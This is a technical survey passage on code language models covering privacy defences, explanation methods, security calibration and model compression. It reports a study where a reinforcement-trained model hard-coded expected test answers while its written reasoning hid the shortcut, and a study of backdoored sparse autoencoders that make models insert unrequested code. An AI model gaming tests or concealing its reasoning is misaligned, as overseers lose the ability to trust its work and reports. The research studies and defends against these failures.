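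The researchers set δ in the formal guarantee to 1/N, where N is the number of training examples. A procedure that published one randomly chosen example in full would satisfy a guarantee with that δ, so a much smaller value would be safer. The guarantee also weakens when data is repeated, because it applies to single examples. If a password appears in k examples, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ grows to $e^{k\varepsilon}$, which is about 485 million for 20 copies at ε = 1.

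### Whether privacy costs performance

Catal and colleagues report that differential privacy caused no significant loss in pass@1, pass@5 or pass@10 on HumanEval, or on 45 tasks they made from their own training data. But their test had little chance of finding a loss. They compared the private and ordinary versions of six models with a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the changes by size and checks whether the gains and losses balance. If differential privacy had no effect, each change would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, giving 2⁶ = 64 equally likely patterns. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/64, or 0.031, and it requires all six changes to be in the same direction.

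If even one model's score changes in the opposite direction from the others, the p-value is at least 4/64, or 0.063. Suppose five models lost 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 points on HumanEval and the sixth gained 1. The average loss would be 4 points, but the difference would still not be significant. The result therefore doesn't rule out a moderate loss or a gain.

The same test did show that perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts held-out code, was significantly higher at ε = 1 and 0.1. The p-value was 0.031, which means that all six models got worse. The increases were slight and may not affect whether programs work, but they are evidence that the models learned less about the new code when trained privately.

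The 45 in-domain tasks are also a weak test of usefulness. With so few tasks, a score of 50 per cent has a 95 per cent interval of about 15 points either way. The tasks came from the training split, so a model could pass some of them through memorisation. Memorisation should favour the ordinary models, yet the private models matched them. But the private models would also match them if fine-tuning had barely improved either group's scores. To rule this out, an evaluator has to measure how much ordinary fine-tuning helps and how much of that gain remains with private training.

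The figures in this comparison come from Grigorenko and colleagues at the software company JetBrains. They fine-tuned Mellum, a code-completion model with 4 billion weights, on the company's internal code. The last column is calculated from their scores.

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Private fine-tuning | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text overlap with the real code | 69.3 | 75.3 | 74.8 | 92 per cent |
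| Longest run of matching lines | 0.532 | 0.643 | 0.613 | 73 per cent |
| Rating by a judging model | 0.676 | 0.753 | 0.730 | 70 per cent |

Membership inference had a ROC-AUC of 0.901 against the ordinary model and 0.606 against the differentially private one. But the private model was trained on 80,000 examples and the ordinary one on 8 million, so the effects of clipping and noise on privacy and performance can't be separated from the effect of less data. The private model's ε was about 30, which allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of roughly 10 trillion when one training example is added or removed. This makes the formal guarantee almost meaningless, so the case for the method depends on the measured resistance to attack.

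Results on ordinary text are less encouraging. In Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' tests on student essays and medical cases, differential privacy removed most of the benefit of fine-tuning. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found that differential privacy cut one measure of leaked names in hospital records by over 60 per cent, but results varied substantially between training runs. Both studies used different models and tasks from the studies on code, so they don't contradict those results, but they are a reason to measure the loss in performance in each new setting.

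Catal and colleagues also found that energy use (p = 0.30) and training time (p = 0.28) increased, but neither increase was statistically significant. These results come from the same six models, so a modest effect on either remains possible.

The evidence supports differential privacy as a way to reduce memorisation during fine-tuning. It also suggests that differential privacy doesn't ruin a model's general programming ability, but doesn't show that the loss in that ability is negligible. A better test would set the largest acceptable loss in advance, say 2 points, then check whether the confidence interval for the actual loss lies entirely below it.

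### De-duplication, secret removal and unlearning

Other defences remove private data before training or try to remove its influence from a trained model. They differ mainly in what a developer must know in advance.

| Method | When it applies | What the developer has to identify | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-duplication | Before training | Repeated text | Secrets that appear once, and rewritten copies of code |
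| Secret removal | Before training | Strings that look like secrets | Secrets in unusual formats or ordinary sentences |
| Differential privacy | During training | Nothing | Data repeated across many examples |
| Unlearning | After training | The items to forget | Items not on the list, and answers to other prompts |

De-duplication helps because models memorise repeated text more readily. In Meeus and colleagues' Python data, functions that the largest model reproduced nearly word for word had an average of 4.8 near-identical copies in the training data, compared with 0.2 for functions it didn't reproduce. Functions that it reproduced in different code had few near-identical copies, but an average of 83 other functions had similar meaning, compared with 14 for functions it didn't reproduce. Removing only textual copies would therefore leave much of the copied logic in place. The researchers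 recommend removing semantic duplicates as well, though this could also remove useful variety from the training data.

Removing secrets from the training data offers the most certainty for the secrets a scanner finds, because a model can't memorise text it wasn't trained on. But scanners mostly match known formats, and *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* notes that they miss credentials in natural-language instructions.

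Unlearning adjusts a finished model so that it stops producing particular items. It takes far less computing time than retraining. *Scrub It Out!* (2025) cites a reduction from 900–1,800 days on one graphics processor to about a minute and a half. Gu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Sensitive Information Leakage in LLMs4Code through Machine Unlearning*, more than halved the leak rate of the code model AIXCoder with little effect on its programming. However, unlearning made their models more likely to reveal private details that the prompt hadn't asked for. Meeus and colleagues found that every method they tried for suppressing memorised functions after training made the model somewhat less useful. The best method trained the model to prefer a rewritten function with the same behaviour, which reduces copied text but can't protect the logic.

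The methods work best together. De-duplication and secret removal come first because they also make differential privacy more effective by reducing the number of copies it has to hide. Unlearning is more useful for problems found later. If a working password has leaked, its owner should replace it immediately, because changing one model does not remove the password from other models or from copies of the repository.

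### When privacy hinders auditing

Yang and colleagues point out that code owners can also use membership inference to detect whether somebody trained a model on their work without permission. *Analyzing Code Provenance in LLMs for Programming Education* (2026) proposes a similar test to show teachers whether a model has probably seen an assignment. A developer who weakens membership inference to protect secrets also makes these tests less reliable. An owner has a good chance of recognising a file that the model trained on at a ROC-AUC of 0.901, but at 0.606 the verdict on any single file is little better than a guess.

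The conflict is smaller for an owner with many files, who can combine weak evidence from each. Suppose an owner scores 100 snippets of their own code and 100 comparable snippets that the model can't have seen. If the model didn't train on the owner's code, the ROC-AUC should be close to 0.5, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{n + m + 1}{12\,nm}} = \sqrt{\frac{201}{12 \times 100 \times 100}} \approx 0.041$$

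A result of 0.606 would be 2.6 standard errors above 0.5, which would happen by chance only about 1 per cent of the time. Differential privacy's guarantee weakens as the number of related examples grows, so it protects repeated passwords poorly but also allows this kind of audit. De-duplication can remove the copies of a password while leaving an owner's many different files as evidence. A developer could therefore protect individual secrets without making a large audit impossible, although the audit would need more files under a stronger privacy setting.

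This calculation assumes that the snippets are independent and that the two groups differ only in whether the model saw them. Files from one project resemble each other, so the true error is larger than calculated. If the unseen files are newer or use different libraries, the model may predict them less accurately for that reason alone, and the owner could accuse an innocent developer.

Owners can't compute these scores without the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. *Effective Code Membership Inference for Code Completion Models via Adversarial Prompts* (2025) warns that simple tests often miss training data in large models, because these models can produce a correct completion that differs from the original. *Are AI Coders Snitches?* (2025) raises the question of whether a renamed or restructured copy should count as a member of the training data,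 which matters when developers rewrite code before training on it.

Code owners without access to token probabilities have to rely on extraction, where a distinctive passage of their code in the output is more persuasive evidence of training use than a score. Differential privacy also makes such passages rarer. Developers who use it can compensate by publishing their data sources or letting an independent auditor inspect them, which would show owners whether their code was used without extracting anyone's secrets from the model.

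## Judging explanations of a code model's output

A developer deciding whether to accept a suggested function needs to know what it assumes and why it fits the project. *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* (2026) points out that assistants usually describe only what their code does, not the alternatives or trade-offs. An auditor tracing a vulnerability needs to know which part of the prompt or repository led the model to write it. Researchers want to know how the model produces its output in general.

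An explanation of a code model's output should be faithful, meaning that it describes what actually caused the output. An evaluator has to test faithfulness and usefulness separately, because an explanation can sound sensible without being faithful, and a faithful one can be too technical to help anyone review code.

### Explanations that highlight the input

Suppose a model screens code for vulnerabilities and gives this function a 92 per cent probability of being vulnerable:

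```python
def load_user(name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query)
```

The model's answer is right, because a hostile `name` could change the database command. But the model may have detected that the code joins text unsafely, or it may only have learned that functions with a variable called `query` are often vulnerable.

An attention map is the easiest explanation to produce for an open model. It uses shading to show the attention weights, which control how much information each token receives from the others. These weights are weak evidence of what caused the output, because information from different tokens mixes as it passes through the layers. A high weight on one position may reflect information that came from another position.

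Token attribution measures the effect of changing the input. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear formula with one weight per token. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which is a feature's average contribution over every order in which the features could be added:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

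Here F is the set of features and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The example below uses invented figures and two features, the unsafe join and the variable name. A tester removes the join by deleting `+ name +`, which leaves two adjacent strings that Python combines automatically. The tester removes the variable name by changing `query` to `text`.

| Unsafe join | Variable name | Probability of "vulnerable" |
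|---|---|---|
| Present | `query` | 0.92 |
| Removed | `query` | 0.88 |
| Present | `text` | 0.35 |
| Removed | `text` | 0.25 |

The join adds 0.10 without the name `query` and 0.04 with it, so its Shapley value is 0.07. The name adds 0.63 without the join and 0.57 with it, for a value of 0.60. The two values sum to 0.67, the difference between the first and last rows.

Calculating exact Shapley values takes 2ⁿ runs for n features, or more than a thousand trillion for 50 tokens. In practice, SHAP samples combinations of features or groups the tokens. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) describes FeatureSHAP, which scores meaningful parts of a prompt instead of single tokens, so a prompt with five parts has only 32 combinations.

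A counterfactual explanation gives a small edit to the input that would have changed the model's answer. For example, the model would have called the function safe if the variable had been named `text`. Such explanations are easy to understand, but there may be many such edits, and the search may not find the most informative one.

### The removal test

Suppose an attention map highlights `+ name +`, while SHAP highlights `query`. To compare them, a tester removes or replaces the tokens h that each method highlights and measures how far the model's output p falls:

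$$\text{drop} = p(x) - p(x \text{ without } h)$$

Removing the join lowers the probability by 4 points, and renaming `query` lowers it by 57. SHAP's explanation is therefore more faithful than the attention map, although a security expert would probably find the map more convincing. SHAP's explanation also shows that the model got the right answer for a bad reason and would miss the same flaw under another variable name.

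The test needs a control, such as changing the same number of tokens chosen at random. If renaming any variable lowered the probability by 50 points, the result for `query` would mean little. A tester can also keep only the highlighted tokens and check whether the model still gives its original answer.

Removing tokens can break the code. Deleting `query` instead of renaming it would leave a line that starts with an equals sign, and the model might react to the syntax error. *Learning to Explain* (2026) warns that such unnatural inputs make it harder to draw causal conclusions. The test can also miss a cause if two tokens carry the same information and the tester removes only one. The test also somewhat favours LIME and SHAP because they compute their scores from similar edits.

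Another test makes a harmless renaming, such as `db` to `conn`, and generates the explanation again. If the model's answer stays the same, the explanation should highlight the same places. This test can expose an unstable explanation method even when the correct explanation is unknown. But a method that always highlighted the first line would pass, so stability doesn't establish faithfulness.

### Where the methods disagree

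Explanation methods often disagree even on a short input. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) gives an example with 13 tokens of ordinary text. No two methods chose the same four most important tokens, and 12 of the 13 appeared in at least one method's top four. Some of this disagreement comes from the fixed cut-off of four and from methods highlighting different words in the same phrase. Comparing the methods by phrase and letting the number of tokens vary would be fairer.

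Most of the early studies that Yang and colleagues reviewed concerned classifiers, which give a single answer. A generated function contains many tokens, and the reason for choosing a library may differ from the reason for adding a bracket, so an evaluator has to decide which part of the output to explain before comparing explanation methods.

*Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares the attention of six models, including GPT-4, with that of programmers. The models consistently focused on different parts of a task description than the programmers did. The researchers examined 211 incorrect programs and found five attention patterns that could explain many of the errors. Programmers often preferred attention maps made by altering the prompt to those made by other methods.

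*Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation* (2024) found that five models paid less and less attention to the prompt as their programs got longer. It also cites a study in which models wrote more accurate database queries when their attention was closer to that of programmers. This suggests that human attention can be a useful guide, but a mismatch isn't necessarily a fault, because a model can have the same information without moving through the code in the same way. *Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code* (2026) notes that programmers jump back and forth across many files to work out what a program does.

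### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's hidden state, the numbers the model computes internally. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) asked three models whether pieces of code were vulnerable, and they answered correctly 40 to 51 per cent of the time. Linear probes of their hidden states were right 69 to 82 per cent of the time. The models evidently had information about vulnerabilities that their answers didn't reflect.

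Probes can also make predictions before a model writes any code. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) trains them on the hidden state at the end of the prompt to predict whether the program will work and be secure. It tries 40 configurations per model. The best of the 40 may have scored well by chance, so an evaluator has to test the chosen probe on fresh tasks.

A score for each token is more useful to an auditor than one verdict. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) compares the hidden state at each token with a direction that represents secure code. In its example, the hidden states align with this direction in the secure function and point away from it in the insecure function. This could help locate a flaw, since many vulnerabilities depend on a single call or an incorrect length.

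A probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. To find out, a researcher has to change the hidden state and see whether the output changes. This is difficult because one artificial neuron can respond to several unrelated things, such as Python syntax and Korean text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate them. It converts the hidden state x into a longer list of features a, most of them zero, and then reconstructs x from that list. Training minimises

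$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_0$$

where x̂ is the reconstruction, ‖a‖₀ is the number of active features and λ sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity.

Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-2b, a small model that solved 29.9 per cent of the MBPP problems, for features linked to correct code. One feature predicted incorrect programs with an F1 of 0.821, which they describe as reliable enough for an alarm. But flagging every program as incorrect would give a recall of 1, a precision of 0.701 and a slightly higher F1 of 0.824. The feature's ROC-AUC was only about 0.6, so it separates incorrect programs from correct ones only slightly better than chance.

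Tahimic and Cheng also tested whether a different feature affects the output. Strengthening it fixed 4.04 per cent of the incorrect programs but broke 14.66 per cent of the correct ones. Out of 100 programs, that would fix about three and break about four. They suggest strengthening the feature only when the alarm predicts an error. However, at the threshold they report, the alarm flags about 98 per cent of all programs, so this restriction would protect very few correct ones.

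The evidence that the model uses this feature is stronger. Preventing the model from writing the feature's direction into its hidden state broke 83.6 per cent of the correct programs, compared with 19.0 per cent for an unrelated feature. The output often became only comments or was empty, so the feature may help the model to write any code, correct or not.

### A model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they write a program, and developers can read this reasoning without special tools. The reasoning affects the code. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* (2025) gave models reasoning of different quality in the same format. Reasoning by GPT-5-Mini led to a 7.5 per cent higher pass@1 than reasoning by a model with 7 billion weights, and poor reasoning could be worse than none.

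A code model's reasoning may leave out what most influenced its program. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) studies Gemma3-4B trained with reinforcement learning to pass tests it could see. The model often wrote a table of the expected answers instead of solving the problem, while its reasoning described only generic debugging. These programs passed the visible tests but often failed the hidden ones. Three modified training methods made the model more likely to mention the shortcut, but didn't necessarily stop it from using one. A reviewer who read about the shortcut in the reasoning could still reject the program.

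Removal tests can also be applied to a model's reasoning. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) gradually shortens the reasoning on tasks that six models had solved, to find how much of it the models can lose and still succeed. If a model gives the same program without a step, that step probably wasn't necessary. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026) points out that ordinary benchmarks can't show whether a step was necessary, because they score only the final program. A tester can also insert an error into the reasoning and check whether it carries over into the code.

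### Stated confidence in security

A model can also state how likely its code is to be secure, which would help developers decide what to check. Its confidence is calibrated if, for example, 80 per cent of the programs it rates at 80 per cent are secure. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which sorts N programs into groups by confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{N}\,\lvert \text{share secure}_i - \text{average confidence}_i \rvert$$

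where nᵢ is the number of programs in group i. A model that is always certain but right only 20 per cent of the time has an error of 0.8.

In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) had three models write a total of 36,000 programs for 100 security-sensitive Python tasks. They then asked each model, in a separate request, for the probability that its program was secure. They counted a program as secure if it passed the functional tests and withstood the attacks.

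| Result | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-2.0-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working programs | 35.6% | 54.0% | 14.0% |
| Secure programs | 14.0% | 16.8% | 6.2% |
| Calibration error | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Calibration error, working programs only | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Insecure programs rated 80% or higher, as a share of all programs | 33.9% | 17.5% | 38.3% |

All three models were overconfident on average. The last row understates the danger of trusting a high rating, because it divides by all programs rather than only the highly rated ones. Even if every secure GPT-4o-mini program had a high rating, 33.9 out of every 47.9 highly rated programs would be insecure, or 71 per cent. In their discussion, Siddiq and colleagues instead put the share of highly rated programs that are insecure at about 33 per cent.

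Part of the overconfidence comes from a mismatch between the question and the scoring. The model was told to assume that the program worked, but broken programs were scored as insecure, so a model could answer well and still appear overconfident. Excluding broken programs reduced the calibration error by 31 to 39 per cent, so the mismatch doesn't explain all of it. The paper also gives lower figures for the same benchmark without explaining the difference. For GPT-4o-mini, the rate in the last row is 16.9 per cent in one place and 33.9 per cent in another, so the direction of the finding is more trustworthy than its size.

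Confidence estimates based on token probabilities had a calibration error of about 0.80, probably because a model can assign a high probability to the next token even when the program is insecure. Another method had almost no error, but only because it set the confidence for each task to the share of programs that had passed the security tests, and an evaluator who already has those results doesn't need the estimate.

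The models did worse when they had to repair known vulnerabilities in real repositories. Of GPT-4o-mini's patches, 16.4 per cent were secure, and almost all the rest (83.2 per cent of the total) were insecure but had a high rating. Many of these insecure patches didn't build, which Siddiq and colleagues consider the main reason for the model's larger error. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash are old models, and the study doesn't show how well current frontier models judge their own code.

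### Whether explanations improve decisions

People's opinions of an explanation are weak evidence of its value. Participants rated FeatureSHAP's explanations as faithful and useful, but they could only judge their plausibility because they couldn't see what caused the model's output. In *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs* (2025), 78 per cent of participants found one kind of explanation for code completion informative, but only 53.6 per cent agreed with the model's rationales. People may disagree with an accurate explanation if the model's actual rationale was strange.

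Explanations can also make people accept more code without making them better at judging it. Li, Treude and Turel (2025) found in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* that AI-written comments significantly influenced how much AI-generated code programmers adopted, regardless of expertise. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites earlier evidence that even incorrect explanations increase reliance on AI.

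*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, 2026) measured how accurately 86 Python programmers judged assertions, which are statements that check a program's behaviour. They judged 74 per cent of the correct assertions and 49 per cent of the incorrect ones accurately, with similar confidence in both cases. Explanations in plain language gave no overall benefit.

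To test whether explanations help people judge code, an experiment has to include both sound and flawed suggestions. If an explanation raises acceptance of sound code from 60 to 75 per cent and of flawed code from 40 to 55 per cent, it has made people more trusting but no better at telling the two apart. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) found that participants followed the AI's advice most often when they received moderate explanations. It didn't test whether explanations help people notice wrong advice, and it recommends a larger study that varies both the explanation and the correctness of the advice.

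### When an explanation tool carries a backdoor

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can affect security because researchers also use them to control models. Researchers insert the SAE into the running model and replace the original hidden state with the SAE's reconstruction of it. Anyone who has altered the SAE can then influence the output without changing the model's own weights.

*Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) tested altered sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on three models with up to 8 billion weights. At a typical layer, the altered SAEs made the models add a harmless, unrequested line to about nine out of ten programs. A version that responded to a trigger worked reliably only at some layers of one model. For two of the models, standard measures of SAE quality barely changed, so a user who checked only those measures could easily miss the alteration. The measures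 worsened more clearly at some layers of the third model.

The experiment shows that the attack is possible, but not how well it would work with a harmful payload or a frontier model. Ahlers and colleagues trained each altered SAE only once per layer and didn't test whether a defender could detect it by other means. The attacker also has to persuade someone to download the SAE and insert it into a model. This is a risk of using untrusted software inside a model, and it doesn't mean that making a model easier to explain makes it less secure. Attention maps and written reasoning don't require such an external component.

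An SAE that only reads saved hidden states can't change the model's output this way. A team that needs to insert an SAE into the model can get it from a trusted source and compare the model's programs with and without it, using varied prompts in case only certain inputs trigger an attack. Ahlers and colleagues recommend similar checks but haven't tested them. The comparison would be worthwhile even without an attacker, because an unaltered SAE can also make a model perform worse. Inserting one into Llama 3.1 8B reduced its pass rate on HumanEval from 67.6 per cent to a median of 20.1 per cent across layers. An explanation of the impaired model may not apply to the model that developers use.

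## Making a model smaller and testing it again

Model compression reduces the memory or computation a model needs, so it can run on a laptop or serve more users from one graphics processor. Compression also changes the model's output, so the original model's test results may not apply to the compressed copy.

### How quantisation works

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, usually 8 or 4 instead of 16 or 32. A simple 4-bit method stores each weight as a whole number from −7 to 7, with one scale for a group of weights, chosen so that the weight largest in absolute value becomes 7 or −7. Among the four invented weights below, the largest absolute value is 1.30, so the scale is 1.30/7, or about 0.186. Dividing each weight by the scale and rounding gives the stored number, and multiplying that by the scale gives the weight the model uses. At 8 bits, the stored numbers range from −127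 to 127 and the scale is about 0.0102.

| Original weight | Stored at 4 bits | Weight in use | Stored at 8 bits | Weight in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 2 | 0.371 | 41 | 0.420 |
| −1.30 | −7 | −1.300 | −127 | −1.300 |
| 0.07 | 0 | 0.000 | 7 | 0.072 |
| 0.88 | 5 | 0.929 | 86 | 0.880 |

If the input to each weight is 1, the original weights add up to 0.07, the 8-bit weights to 0.072, and the 4-bit weights to zero. Most errors of this size make no difference, but one can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely, and the model then generates the rest of the program based on that different token.

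Practical methods reduce the rounding error by using a separate scale for each small group of weights. *Is Quantization a Deal-breaker?* (Afrin, Xu and Mastropaolo, 2025) uses AWQ, which runs sample text through the model to find the roughly 1 per cent of weights that matter most and protects them from most of this error. These methods are static, meaning that they fix the scales in advance. Dynamic quantisation calculates some of the scales while the model runs, which adds computation.

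In theory, a model with 7 billion weights needs 14 GB at 16 bits per weight and 3.5 GB at 4 bits. Actual savings are smaller because the scales take up space and some parts of the model usually stay at higher precision. In the privacy study by Haque and colleagues, the 4-bit copy of Pythia-410M occupied about 377 MB, although 410 million weights at 4 bits each would need only 205 MB.

### Pruning, distillation and low-rank fine-tuning

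Pruning removes the weights or neurons that contribute least to a model's output. Setting half the weights to zero doesn't save memory or computation if the software still stores the zeros and multiplies by them. Removing whole neurons makes the model smaller on any hardware, but it is less selective than removing individual weights.

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The student learns from the teacher's probabilities as well as its final answers, by minimising

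$$L = -\frac{T^2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{softmax}\left(\frac{p_i}{T}\right) \cdot \log\, \text{softmax}\left(\frac{q_i}{T}\right)$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the teacher's and student's raw scores for example i, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. A higher temperature T makes the probabilities less extreme. If the teacher scores "vulnerable" at 4 and "safe" at 0, the probabilities are 98 and 2 per cent at T = 1, and 73 and 27 per cent at T = 4. The softer values make it easier for the student to learn which cases the teacher found borderline.

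*A Metamorphic Testing Perspective on Knowledge Distillation for Language Models of Code* (Awal, Rochan and Roy, 2025) describes Compressor, a method that searches for a small architecture that fits a memory limit and then distils the teacher model into it. Compressor shrank CodeBERT from 476 MB to 3 MB with little loss of accuracy. The paper also gives CodeBERT's energy use on a laptop as 0.32 kWh. This figure must cover thousands of predictions, because one prediction takes 1.5 seconds and a laptop drawing 100 watts uses only about 0.00004 kWh in that time.

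A small model can also learn from a large model's written answers. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) asks DeepSeek R1 whether pairs of programs in different languages do the same job, then fine-tunes two small models on R1's reasoning and conclusions.

Low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA, saves memory during training. It leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, LoRA trains 65,536 weights instead of W's 16.8 million, or 0.4 per cent as many. The finished model is no smaller. A variant called QLoRA also quantises the unchanged weights, and Fang and colleagues cite a study that used it to fine-tune models with up to 34 billion weights in less than 24 GB of memory.

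| Method | Memory in use | Time and energy in use | Work beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | Up to half at 8 bits and three-quarters at 4 bits saved, compared with 16 bits | Usually lower, but converting the weights adds some work | Little; some methods need sample text |
| Pruning | Lower if the software doesn't store the zeros | Lower if the software skips the zeros | Choosing what to remove, often followed by retraining |
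| Distillation | Depends on the student's size | Much lower for a small student | Training the student |
| Low-rank fine-tuning | No saving | No saving | Less memory than ordinary fine-tuning |

### Quantised models and reworded prompts

Fang and colleagues tested 12 models with 350 million to 33 billion weights, three each from the LLaMA, DeepSeek, CodeGen and StarCoder families. They altered prompts by capitalising letters, replacing words with synonyms or translating the text into German and back, then compared each original model with its quantised copy. On unaltered prompts, quantisation lowered performance by an average of only 0.36 per cent at 8 bits and 1.19 per cent at 4 bits.

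The quantised copy was more robust in 65 of the 126 experiments (51.59 per cent) and the original in 54 (42.86 per cent), with seven ties. If each of the 119 untied experiments were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 36 per cent of the time. The experiments also overlap, because the extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP contain the same problems with more tests. The result is evidence that quantisation doesn't generally make generators fragile, but it doesn't show that quantisation makes them more robust.

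The study's conclusion says the quantised models won 59.72 per cent of the experiments, but their overall share was 51.59 per cent. The higher figure matches the results on MBPP and its extended version alone, where the quantised models won 43 of 72 experiments. That leaves them 22 wins in the 54 experiments on HumanEval and its extended version, where the original models did better, with 29.

Fang and colleagues also found that quantisation tended to make models with 1 to 3 billion weights more robust and models above 7 billion less robust. LLaMA fits this pattern on MBPP, where quantisation helped the 1-billion model in all six experiments and the 8-billion model in none. StarCoder doesn't, because the quantised copy of its 15-billion model was more robust than the original in four of six. Three sizes per family are too few to choose a model by this pattern, so it is better to test each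 one.

Some of the rewordings also changed the task. The task in one prompt was to check whether a tuple (a fixed list of values) "has any none value", where None is Python's marker for a missing value. After translation, the phrase became "has no value". The worked example still showed what the programmer wanted, and the quantised models followed it while the originals didn't. Using the example was helpful, but the originals' wrong answers are weak evidence of fragility because the reworded sentence described a different task.

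In a separate test, Fang and colleagues added random noise to the weights, and most of the quantised models tolerated more noise than the originals. This result has little bearing on how the models handle reworded prompts, and the comparison may have been unfair. The researchers write that they added noise only to "gradient-related parameters", which probably means weights that training can still adjust. Quantisation software often locks the rounded weights, so much of each quantised model may have received no noise.

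### What the Relative Robustness Score measures

To decide which copy was more robust, Fang and colleagues introduced the Relative Robustness Score:

$$\text{RRS} = \frac{\text{pass@1}_{\text{original, clean}} - \text{pass@1}_{\text{original, changed}}}{\text{pass@1}_{\text{quantised, clean}} - \text{pass@1}_{\text{quantised, changed}}}$$

A score above 1 favours the quantised model. The score divides the original model's drop in percentage points by the quantised model's, so it doesn't account for differences in their starting performance, although the researchers write that it does. Suppose the original falls from 60 to 48 per cent and the quantised model from 40 to 30 per cent. The score is 12/10, or 1.2, which favours the quantised model, even though that model lost 25 per cent of its starting performance and the original only 20 per cent.

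Multiplying the score by the ratio of the clean pass rates corrects this:

$$1.2 \times \frac{40}{60} = 0.8 = \frac{20\%}{25\%}$$

The corrected score favours the original. In this example, the correction would change which model is favoured for any score between 1 and 1.5. In the study itself, it would usually change little because the clean pass rates were so close. The flaw would matter more when comparing a teacher with a much weaker student.

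Small drops are a bigger problem for the study's scores. The highest score on the extended HumanEval set was 5.999, for CodeGen-2B. That could result from the original losing six problems and the quantised copy losing one, a difference of 3 percentage points on 164 problems. The score is undefined if the quantised model loses nothing, and negative if one model improves while the other gets worse. An evaluator can avoid these problems by reporting all four pass rates and a confidence interval for the difference between the two drops.

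### Distilled and pruned models under attack

Small classifiers have become less robust after compression. Awal, Rochan and Roy (2025), in *Model Compression vs. Adversarial Robustness*, compressed CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART by pruning, quantisation and distillation. The compressed models performed about as well as the originals on ordinary inputs, but four attacks that alter code without changing what it does fooled them more easily. Distilled models lost the most robustness.

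These results don't contradict those of Fang and colleagues. The attacks on the small models searched for damaging names, while Fang and colleagues applied random synonyms and a fixed translation procedure, which are much weaker tests. The tasks also differed, since the small models classified or summarised code and the larger ones wrote it. Neither study included a search for the most damaging prompts for a large quantised generator, so its resistance to a determined attacker remains unknown.

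Awal and colleagues found that distilled student models lost up to 285 per cent more performance under attack than their teachers. At that rate, a student would lose 38.5 points where its teacher lost 10, though the average difference was presumably smaller. Panichella, in *Metamorphic-Based Many-Objective Distillation of LLMs for Code-related Tasks*, reports that minor changes, such as replacing parameter names with synonyms, were 440 per cent more likely to make compressed models misjudge whether two pieces of code do the same thing. Du, Mukherjee and colleagues, in *What do Compressed Large Language Models Forget?*, found a similar loss of robustness in general language models after distillation and pruning.

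Accuracy can hide such differences. If a teacher and a student each get 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right but have no mistakes in common, they disagree on 20 questions. Awal and colleagues therefore compared the two models' answers and probabilities on the same inputs, and found discrepancies of up to 62 per cent on one of their measures. The student may be right where the teacher was wrong, so a discrepancy isn't always a fault, but it does make the teacher's other test results a poor guide to the student's behaviour.

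Small size alone probably doesn't explain the fragility. In *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025), models with 125 million weights, trained directly rather than shrunk from larger ones, resisted attacks better than DeepSeek-Coder with 1.3 billion. A student learns to match its teacher on a particular set of examples and may match it poorly on unusual ones. Panichella's method, MORPH, therefore includes altered programs in the student's training and treats robustness as one of the goals when choosing its architecture. The student can still inherit the teacher's mistakes, because MORPH assumes that the teacher classifies the altered programs correctly.

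### Membership inference after quantisation

Haque and colleagues ran four membership inference attacks on Pythia models and their quantised copies, then repeated the tests on CodeGen and GPT-Neo. They report ROC-AUC as a percentage, so a score of 50 is equivalent to random guessing. Every attack became significantly less accurate after quantisation (p < 0.05), but the size of the drop varied greatly.

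| Model and precision | ROC-AUC before | ROC-AUC after | Share of the attacker's advantage over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, 8 bits | 64.91 | 64.80 | 0.7 per cent |
| Pythia-410M, 4 bits | 67.11 | 60.39 | 39 per cent |

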